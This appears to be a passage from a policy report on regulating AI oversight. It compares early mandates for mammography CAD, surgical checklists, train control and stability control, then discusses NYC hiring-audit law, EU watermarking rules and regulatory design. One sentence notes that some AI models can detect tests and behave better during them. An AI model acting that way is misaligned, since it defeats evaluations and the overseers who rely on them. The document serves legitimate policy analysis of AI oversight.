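Regulators in medicine and transport have also had to choose between acting on early evidence and waiting for more, and enough time has passed to measure the results in four cases. The US government paid for software that checked radiologists' work, and Ontario pressed its hospitals to use a surgical checklist, because early studies had shown gains. Those gains mostly failed to appear in ordinary use. American railways installed automatic train protection half a century after safety investigators first asked for it. Regulators required electronic stability control in cars once studies in several countries had found that it prevented crashes.

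### Software that checked the radiologist

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether to act on each mark. The FDA approved the software in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare raised its payment. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, 2015). Buying the software was optional, but the payment increased its use almost as much as a mandate would have.

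The evidence behind the payment was thin. A systematic review, *New technologies in screening for breast cancer*, found only four studies of CAD that met its criteria. Most early studies took place in laboratories and used sets of mammograms with far more cancers than a radiologist normally sees. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, for example, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists spotted the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women for more tests, up from 16.9%.

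In that test set, CAD produced about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. In real screening, only about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If the same changes in percentages held there, CAD would find one more cancer per 2,000 women and recall about 140 more healthy women. A test of AI oversight on files full of planted errors can mislead in the same way.

The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three American states. At the seven facilities that adopted the software, the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% after adoption, but radiologists found almost exactly as many cancers as before. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms read with CAD to those read without it. They studied 625,625 mammograms, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries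 to identify which women had cancer.

| Measure | 2007 study: before CAD, after CAD | 2015 study: without CAD, with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15, 4.20 | 4.1, 4.1 |
| Share of cancers found | 80.4%, 84.0% | 87.3%, 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2%, 87.2% | 91.4%, 91.6% |

Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between clinics could explain part of the results. The 2007 study included only 156 women with cancer whose radiologists had used CAD, too few to rule out a useful gain. The 2015 study included 2,520, so it is much less likely to have missed one. It didn't find the earlier study's increase in false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the software's marks.

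Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who sometimes worked with CAD and sometimes without it, and who found 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD on the harder cases. But in an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to flag a visible abnormality if the software had left it unmarked. This looks very much like the automation bias now named in the AI Act.

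By the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have the hard job of acting on that mark while dismissing 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. An engineer who receives thousands of alerts a day from an AI monitor faces the same problem.

By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at more than $400 million a year. In a commentary that MDedge adapted, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, called on Congress to end Medicare's coverage. He also argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they worked in practice. In 2017, ten years after the first large study found no gain, Medicare stopped paying for CAD separately and included it in its general mammogram fee.

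CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a European trial of 31,057 women, found that one reader with CAD matched two readers without it (Yee, *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*). American clinics had mostly used CAD to try to improve a single reader's performance. A health service that already paid for two readers might therefore have had a good reason to buy CAD, while a clinic with one reader had almost none.

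### Testing AI screening before adopting it

The newer AI systems for reading mammograms have undergone a more rigorous test. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas.

The researchers planned several analyses in advance, starting with a safety check of 80,033 women that found no decline in cancer detection, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full group, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

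A higher detection rate doesn't prove that women benefit, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings after a normal result. That number would not fall if AI only found more harmless cancers. Counting interval cancers took more than two years of follow-up.

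Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than the control group's, and the top of the interval is just inside that limit. The result shows that AI screening is unlikely to be much worse, but not whether it prevents interval cancers. Radiologists also found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and they cleared healthy women equally often in both groups.

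The UK's authorities had declined to act on earlier, weaker evidence. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises the government on screening, commissioned a review in 2021. UK NSC's *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (2021) reports that the evidence was "insufficient in quality and quantity". UK NSC's *Use of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists reasons including a lack of good British studies and uncertainty about how well AI detects cancer in different ethnic groups. UK NSC (2023) then told developers that agreement with radiologists on old mammograms was necessary, but that it was also "absolutely vital" to see how AI works in real life. The committee also sponsored a study to find out whether clinicians would trust AI too much.

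That study, EDITH, is a randomised trial of about 660,000 women at some 30 centres. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. In the first, two people read each mammogram. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI decides whether a mammogram needs one reader or two. The researchers set two thresholds before recruiting anyone. To count as better, an AI arm must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. To count as safe on recalls, it must send no more than two additional women per 1,000 for further tests.

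The NHS invited the first women in November 2026, five and a half years after the committee published its review for comment. Such caution can delay diagnoses. British women have about 2.1 million screenings a year, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. If the Swedish gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 carried over, universal AI screening would find about 2,900 more cancers a year. The true figure may differ, since British women wait three years between screenings, and an earlier diagnosis doesn't always save a life. But there was no randomised evidence of such a gain until the Swedish researchers reported their first results in 2023, so the argument that the NHS waited too long is strongest for the last three years.

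The trial costs £10 million (about $13 million), less than two weeks of what Americans spent on CAD in 2015. It also gives AI screening to two-thirds of the participants now. Its weakness may be the detection threshold, which the researchers took from the first MASAI results. A real gain of half a cancer per 1,000 would fall below that threshold, even though it would mean about 1,000 more cancers found each year.

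### Surgical checklists in Ontario

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item surgical safety checklist. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Somebody reads out questions, such as whether the patient has allergies and whether every sponge is accounted for.

Haynes and colleagues tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural town in Tanzania, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2009. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Within weeks, Britain's patient safety agency told every hospital in England and Wales to adopt the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report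 publicly how often they used it.

The study had no control group, so other changes in those hospitals could have contributed, including the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching. The gain in survival came mostly from the poorer hospitals, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals were far more like those four than the poorer ones.

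In 2014 Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a fall of about 20% in the odds to a rise of 3%, which rules out anything close to the halving Haynes and colleagues had found.

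Lucian Leape, a founder of the patient safety movement, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed because teams weren't really using it. Hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but staff can tick all 19 boxes without the team doing the checks. Evidence from South Carolina fits his explanation. Hospitals there that completed a voluntary programme with coaching and local adaptation reduced their death rate after surgery from 3.4% to 2.8% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. But hospitals that volunteer for such a programme may have improved without it.

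Leape's reply is a persuasive defense of the checklist, but it weakens the case for mandating it. A government can require hospitals to report that they completed the checklist, but it can't easily require surgeons to listen. The benefit depended on that listening, which Ontario couldn't inspect. A requirement that recruiters certify they have read an AI debate would have the same problem.

Requiring the checklist early took little of Ontario surgical teams' time. If the checklist takes a team two minutes, it took about 3,500 hours of team time over the 106,370 operations in the later period. If the small fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths, or 55 team hours per death avoided. A measure that takes so little time can be worth keeping even when nobody can show that it works. That wasn't true of CAD, which cost $400 million a year.

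### Train control, fifty years late

Positive train control (PTC) stops a train automatically if the driver passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, first recommended this kind of protection after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, and repeated the advice for decades.

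The obstacle to automatic braking was its cost, since nobody seriously doubted that it would prevent such accidents. When the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) finally wrote the rule in 2010, it estimated 20-year costs of $9.5 billion at a 7% discount rate and $13.2 billion at 3%, against safety benefits of $440 million and $674 million. Costs were about 20 times benefits, and the agency would have struggled to justify the rule if the decision had been its own.

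On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people. Five weeks later, the president signed a law in which Congress required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

The railways missed the deadline. Each railway's equipment had to work with every other's, and the industry had not finished developing it. In October 2015, after railways warned that they would have to stop services, Congress extended the deadline to 2018 and allowed two more years for those that had made enough progress. The FRA announced in December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of required track. During the rollout, speeding trains derailed near Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, and in Washington state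 in 2017, killing three. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have prevented both derailments.

The NTSB counts more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths. That is a strong reason to regret the delay, but it also helps explain the FRA's position. At an illustrative value of $10 million per life, preventing 300 deaths would be worth $3 billion, while the freight railways alone spent more than $10 billion on installation. Including injuries, property damage and the possibility of a train releasing chlorine in a city might change the balance. Without some allowance for such a disaster, the same money would probably have saved more lives elsewhere.

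Both criticisms of the American approach therefore have some merit. The legislature did not act until a crash compelled it to, and then set a deadline without knowing how long the engineering would take. An earlier requirement limited to the busiest passenger lines would have protected many of the people most at risk and given engineers time to solve the technical problems.

### Stability control in cars

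Electronic stability control (ESC) compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Mercedes-Benz began selling cars with it in 1995. For years manufacturers fitted it to only some models, or added it to an existing model from one year to the next, so researchers could compare very similar cars with and without it.

They still had to allow for differences in how much people drove. One method uses crashes that ESC can't influence, such as being hit from behind on a dry road, as a measure of exposure. If *S* is the number of skidding crashes and *N* the number of unaffected ones, with subscript 1 for cars with ESC and 0 for cars without, then

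effectiveness = 1 − (*S*₁/*N*₁) / (*S*₀/*N*₀)

Suppose cars without electronic stability control (ESC) had 100 skidding crashes and 100 crashes of kinds ESC doesn't affect, while cars with ESC had 130 and 200. The ratios of skidding crashes to other crashes are 1 and 0.65, so ESC prevented about 35% of skidding crashes, even though cars with ESC had more of them.

Researchers in different countries got similar results for electronic stability control (ESC). A Japanese study of Toyota cars found about 35% fewer single-car crashes. Swedish researchers found 22% fewer crashes overall, excluding those that ESC couldn't affect, and 38% fewer on ice and snow. In the United States, Farmer, at an institute funded by insurers, found 41% fewer single-vehicle crashes. The studies used different cars, roads and crash records, and some of the researchers had no stake in selling the technology, so a bias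 in any one study is unlikely to explain the similar results in all of them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its electronic stability control (ESC) rule in April 2007 and phased it in, so that every new light vehicle had ESC by September 2011. It estimated that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once the whole fleet had it. Manufacturers already planned to fit it to 71% of new vehicles, so NHTSA credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives, at a cost of about $985 million a year. That is roughly $390,000 to $640,000 per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented.

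NHTSA later estimated that electronic stability control (ESC) saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and more than 7,000 from 2011 through 2015. The 2015 figure is below the 2007 projection because many older cars without ESC were still on the road. NHTSA calculated these estimates by applying ESC's effectiveness, as measured in real crashes, to crash records.

The ESC rule came twelve years after the first cars with ESC went on sale and about four years after the first good crash studies. A faster agency might have saved some lives in between. Few mandates have such strong evidence, though. Voluntary sales slowed the rule, but they also let researchers compare cars with and without ESC, and that comparison justified the rule.

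### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

The size of the early gain was a poor guide to later benefit, and the source of the evidence was a better one. The checklist appeared to halve deaths, and CAD helped readers find a third more cancers in test sets, but both gains largely disappeared in ordinary use.

| Measure | Best evidence when officials acted | Does it rely on people using it well? | Result in ordinary use |
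|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Laboratory tests on selected mammograms | Yes | No gain in accuracy |
| Surgical checklist | Eight hospitals, before and after | Yes | No detectable fall in deaths in Ontario |
| Positive train control | Decades of accident investigations | Hardly | Works, at a very high cost |
| Stability control | Crash records from several countries | No | Thousands of lives saved |

Cars with stability control had been on public roads for years when NHTSA required it. Medicare began paying for CAD before anyone had tracked its results in a large group of ordinary patients. Ontario relied on results from hospitals that had joined a study, with researchers present. In the CAD and Ontario cases, which both disappointed, a study under everyday conditions came later. It could have come first, because hospitals adopted both measures gradually.

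The disappointing measures also depended on a person at each use, while ESC and PTC act automatically. A radiologist had to judge each mark, and a surgical team had to take each question seriously. The automatic seat belts in the State Farm case raised a similar doubt, because owners could detach them. Most oversight architectures, including AI debate, depend on people as the checklist does. A few controls, such as a software permission that stops an agent from sending money, act automatically like ESC, so regulators should need less evidence about human behaviour before requiring them.

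Officials also need a way to notice failure. Researchers discovered that CAD and the checklist had disappointed by using cancer registries and hospital records to compare results with an earlier period or with other clinics. Medicare still took ten years to act on a clear result about CAD in a leading journal, so regulators should be cautious about assuming they would withdraw a failed AI rule within a year.

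The delays had different causes, and better evidence would have shortened only some of them. The UK held back AI screening because it lacked trials, which could still be run. The FRA delayed PTC because of its cost, and more research on braking would not have changed that decision. Officials who ask for more research should therefore be able to name the result that would change their minds, as the committee behind EDITH did. Otherwise the request amounts to a refusal, like the calls for more research that tobacco companies once encouraged.

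### How far the cases can support a rule

Four cases can't establish a general rule, particularly when the researchers who chose them knew the outcomes. CAD and the checklist are famous because large studies contradicted early hopes. Mandates that rested on weak evidence and happened to work attract fewer studies, and nobody can count the lives lost because a regulator never considered a good idea. A different choice of cases could make early action look wiser.

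The cases also can't show which feature mattered most. ESC had strong evidence, needed no cooperation from drivers and was cheap, so any of the three could equally explain its success. PTC separates two of them, because it worked without much human cooperation but was still hard to justify on cost. No case here combines strong evidence with heavy dependence on human attention, though AI screening may become one. AI screening is also the most informative case for AI oversight, because people and software share the same task.

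The comparison with AI is weakest on stability over time. Tyres grip the road in much the same way every year, so crash studies from 2003 were still a good guide in 2012. Providers may replace an AI model within months, and the UK trial already has to plan for this by comparing several vendors' systems near the end of the trial. A rule about AI oversight could therefore rest on strong evidence about software that is no longer used. Some AI models can also detect a test and may behave better during it, which cars don't do.

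The range of tasks is another difference. A mammogram is read to answer one question, and doctors usually know the right answer within a few years. High-risk AI covers hiring, lending, policing and much else, and for many of those decisions no one ever learns whether they were right. Bommasani and colleagues point out that medicine can give priority to randomised trials because it has stronger scientific foundations, while AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Their historical comparisons are reasonable for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but they can't show whether a particular form of debate or monitoring works.

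None of the four measures guarded against a catastrophe that had never happened. PTC comes closest, because the worst imaginable chemical release from a train would kill far more people than all the accidents in the NTSB's count. For such risks, accident records understate the value of a safeguard, and it would be indefensible to wait until there were enough failures to analyse. The case for acting early is much weaker for screening job applicants, where failures are frequent enough to study.

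Trials of AI oversight can be faster than trials of mammography. The Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 women and years of follow-up because interval cancers are rare and slow to appear. A provider can randomly assign thousands of loan or job applications to different oversight arrangements in a few weeks, and software can record every step. Long delays before the first trial are therefore harder to excuse for AI oversight than they were for mammography.

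## Choosing and drafting the rule

A regulator can run a trial of AI debate without requiring anyone to use it. It has several other instruments short of a full mandate, and some need much less evidence because a mistake does less harm. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that these instruments aren't interchangeable. Voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute, but companies can ignore it without penalty. A statute can impose a duty that companies struggle to carry out until someone writes the details, as happened with Article 14.

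| Instrument | What speaks for it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Costs providers nothing and gives nobody false confidence | Signs that the harm is small or that providers already prevent it |
| Guidance | Quick to publish and correct | A plausible reason to expect a benefit |
| Reporting duty | Produces data for later decisions | Signs of a risk worth tracking |
| Regulatory sandbox | Tests a design on real work while it affects few people | Early results good enough to justify a trial |
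| Triggered requirement | Costs little until the danger appears | A test that detects the trigger, and a safeguard that will be ready |
| Performance requirement | Leaves providers free to change technique | A measure of the result that providers can't easily game |
| Design requirement | Easy to inspect | Independent trials in ordinary use, against cheaper alternatives |

A full mandate is a performance or design requirement that binds every provider at once.

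### Instruments short of a mandate

Voluntary guidance suits a method like the single critique, which has helped AI judges in a few experiments and would be easy for a provider to try. But careless companies won't follow guidance, whereas reporting duties bind all the companies they cover. Because these duties are process requirements, a regulator can justify them before it knows which safeguards work, but it needs staff who can understand the reports and a clear definition of who must file them.

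The EU recently extended priority access to its regulatory sandboxes to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies volunteer for sandboxes, so they may be more careful than average, like the South Carolina hospitals that joined the checklist programme. If every participant ran debates, the authority would learn that providers can build the software, but not whether recruiters decide better with it. To find that out, participants would have to assign applications at random to debate or to a cheaper arrangement.

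A triggered requirement takes effect only when a specified event occurs. During the dispute over California's SB 1047, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued for "if-then commitments", which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. For example, the developer of a model that could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons might have to show that a determined person couldn't get such advice from it. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still agree on the rule, because until then developers only have to write a plan and keep testing. The rule would also already be in place when the capability appeared, whereas a new law might take two years.

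The Transformer article favoured making companies write such commitments and keep them, but called it premature to fix the details in law, because nobody yet knew which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. Companies that write the details can also write exceptions. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that signatories of the EU's code for general-purpose models have discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors did so. The AI Office replied that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards.

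A trigger can also be an incident or an error rate, which is easier to measure for everyday decisions. Suppose an inspector samples 100 of a provider's decisions and requires a second reviewer if six or more contain a serious mistake. A provider with a true error rate of 3% would reach that threshold by chance about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would stay below it about 18% of the time. A larger sample with a proportionate threshold would make both outcomes less likely. An incident trigger comes too late for rare disasters, as it did for the passengers at Chatsworth.

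### Naming the result or the technique

A design requirement for hiring software might read "the provider must run an AI debate before each rejection". A performance requirement might read "the provider must show that recruiters correct at least 80% of the software's wrong recommendations".

An inspector can check a requirement to use debate in minutes, and a small provider knows what to build. But debate's benefit seems to depend on a critic that is better than the judge at spotting mistakes. Providers may replace either model within months, and the requirement would stay in force even if the benefit disappeared.

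A performance requirement lets a provider switch to a better technique without waiting for the law to change. But performance is hard to measure, and measuring it requires the planted-error tests described earlier. Providers also tend to choose the cheapest design that passes, as nearly all American car makers did when they planned to fit detachable belts instead of airbags.

Legislators can put the required result in the law and the techniques for achieving it in a document that officials can revise more easily, as the EU does with harmonised standards. Companies may use other methods, but the harder it is to prove that those methods work as well, the closer the listed techniques come to being compulsory in practice.

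### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI mandates whose results outsiders have measured. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify candidates.

For tools that select candidates, auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law also imposes no duties when an audit finds a disparity. Employers can publish a low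 ratio and keep using the tool, unless another law prohibits it.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, so the figures can't give an exact compliance rate.

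They also don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that says its recruiters always make up their own minds can conclude that it is exempt. Nominal human review already satisfies too many checklists, and here it can also remove the duty to be audited. The title of *Null Compliance* refers to this problem, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

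Many of the published audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that this could hide ratios below 0.8. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects 40 more applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.64. The rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They don't specify whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole decision, including the recruiter.

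In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. The city's telephone hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes should help with missing audits, but the law sets no threshold for inspectors to enforce.

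The city also did little to allow for learning from the results. Gerchick and colleagues know of no public register of the audits, and they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Even a complete set of audits couldn't show whether discrimination had fallen, because employers didn't have to publish comparable figures before July 2023.

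### Marking AI-generated content in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, which deals with deception by AI-generated content, requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act specifies this result but sets no numerical threshold, and leaves the techniques to a voluntary code of practice.

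According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts drafted the code in consultation with more than 187 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate for showing compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) classifies the code as a design requirement.

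The experts concluded that no single technique can yet meet all four of the Act's criteria. Signatories must therefore use at least two layers of marking where necessary, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, describes the two main layers as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata travels with the file and records that AI made or altered the content, and the signature exposes tampering. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can remain if someone strips the metadata. Providers can also choose to keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce.

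Exceptions allow a single layer for free-form text that can't carry metadata and for systems in closed, physically controlled environments, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. A provider can also use a different technique if it proves to the authorities that the result is equivalent.

There is little evidence on robustness. Signatories must make their marks on AI content withstand ordinary processing, such as screenshots, as well as deliberate removal. But there are no widely accepted benchmarks, so providers will at first rely on their own tests (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). Authorities will have trouble comparing results from different providers. Tools for recognising AI content after someone has removed the marks remain optional because the drafters considered them too immature (Slaughter and May, 2026).

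The loudest dispute has been over text watermarks, which slightly influence the words a model chooses. Critics say this must make the writing worse. Uuk reports that Anthropic denies any practical effect on quality. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with major providers. Neither answer shows how well the watermark survives rewriting.

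The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms that this period has ended, but it is too early for compliance figures like New York's. Signatories must also make their detection tools interoperable by 2 February 2027. For now, a fact-checker may have to try each company's detector in turn.

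The division of labour between the Act and the code is sensible because the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and the list of techniques can be updated without amending the Act. The weak point is that the EU named the result it wanted before there was an agreed way to measure it. New York, by comparison, required a measurement but set no passing threshold. The AI Office could fix the EU's problem by publishing a common test, such as measuring the share of marks that survive a standard set of edits, and having an outside laboratory run it.

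### Who should write the details

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about how specific the law should be for developers of the most advanced AI. A principle might require systems to be safe and secure, while a specific rule might prescribe a testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time.

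Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions on which their recommendation depends. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, although developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that a reader who disputes these assumptions may prefer more specific rules.

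The main objection is that principles are hard to enforce. New York's inspectors missed most of the problems when they only had to compare documents with written requirements, and judging whether a company's oversight is "effective" is much harder. The assumption about uncertainty also fits a large AI laboratory better than a hiring-software company with ten employees. Article 14 already consists largely of principles, and honest companies can't tell when they have complied. Schuett and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for the few developers they had in mind than for providers of high-risk systems in general.

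*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough, and that industry standards bodies make value judgments that elected governments should make. Competition among private regulators would reward better methods of checking. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators might one day oversee.

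Companies might shop for the most lenient regulator. Gerchick and colleagues list similar worries about algorithm audits, including "audit washing", in which an audit makes a bad system look acceptable, and the capture of auditors by the companies that pay them. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the private regulators against the required outcomes. That could work for fraud, which a bank eventually discovers and counts. It would work badly for hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so a lenient regulator and a good one could look alike. The government would need a way to measure such outcomes before it could supervise the market.

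### Which company should carry the duty

The debate proposal would bind providers of hiring software, many of whom build on a general-purpose model from another company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that a weak rule that binds only the downstream company can make the final product less safe.

In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system with safety level *β*₀. A specialist adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to *β*₁. In the simplest version, each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*. The developer receives a share *δ* of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest, and the cost of adding safety rises with its square:

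developer's profit = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Suppose *r* is 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost factors are 1. Each company then earns 2 for every unit of final safety. Without regulation, each adds one unit, because any more would cost more than the extra revenue it brought in. The table applies the formulas to different rules.

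| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the specialist's product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 for the developer's model | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 1.5 for the model and 3 for the product | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

When the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 1.6, the developer can save money by no longer investing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. Final safety then drops from 2 to 1.6. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces final safety, while a minimum below 1.5 changes nothing. A minimum of 3 for the specialist alone would raise final safety to 3 but leave the specialist with no profit.

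Regulating both companies makes both better off. Without regulation, each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds and receives only half the revenue, so both add too little. Requiring a minimum level of safety from each company assures the other that its own investment will pay off.

Laufer and colleagues find this backfiring effect in a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would have invested something in safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. In one numerical example with three specialists, a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the specialists lowered total safety and safety in two of the three uses. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevented the decline.

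The result is a theoretical warning, since nobody has observed the effect in a real AI market. The simplest version assumes that safer products earn more, but employers may not pay extra for software that treats rejected applicants fairly. Every version assumes that companies obey the rules. A weak rule also can't reduce investment by a developer that would have invested nothing anyway. Still, a debate mandate could tempt a model developer to spend less on removing discrimination, in the hope that recruiters would catch it. Also requiring a minimum score for the underlying model on a discrimination test would reduce that temptation. The EU already requires model developers to document their models for downstream providers, but that requirement doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

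### How to recognise a failing mandate

Companies rarely have a reason to report that a rule they follow isn't working, so the regulator has to decide in advance what to monitor.

| What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| The law fixes a technique while models change | The gain shrinks when researchers repeat the test on current models |
| Paperwork replaces checking | Companies report near-perfect compliance and the outcome doesn't improve |
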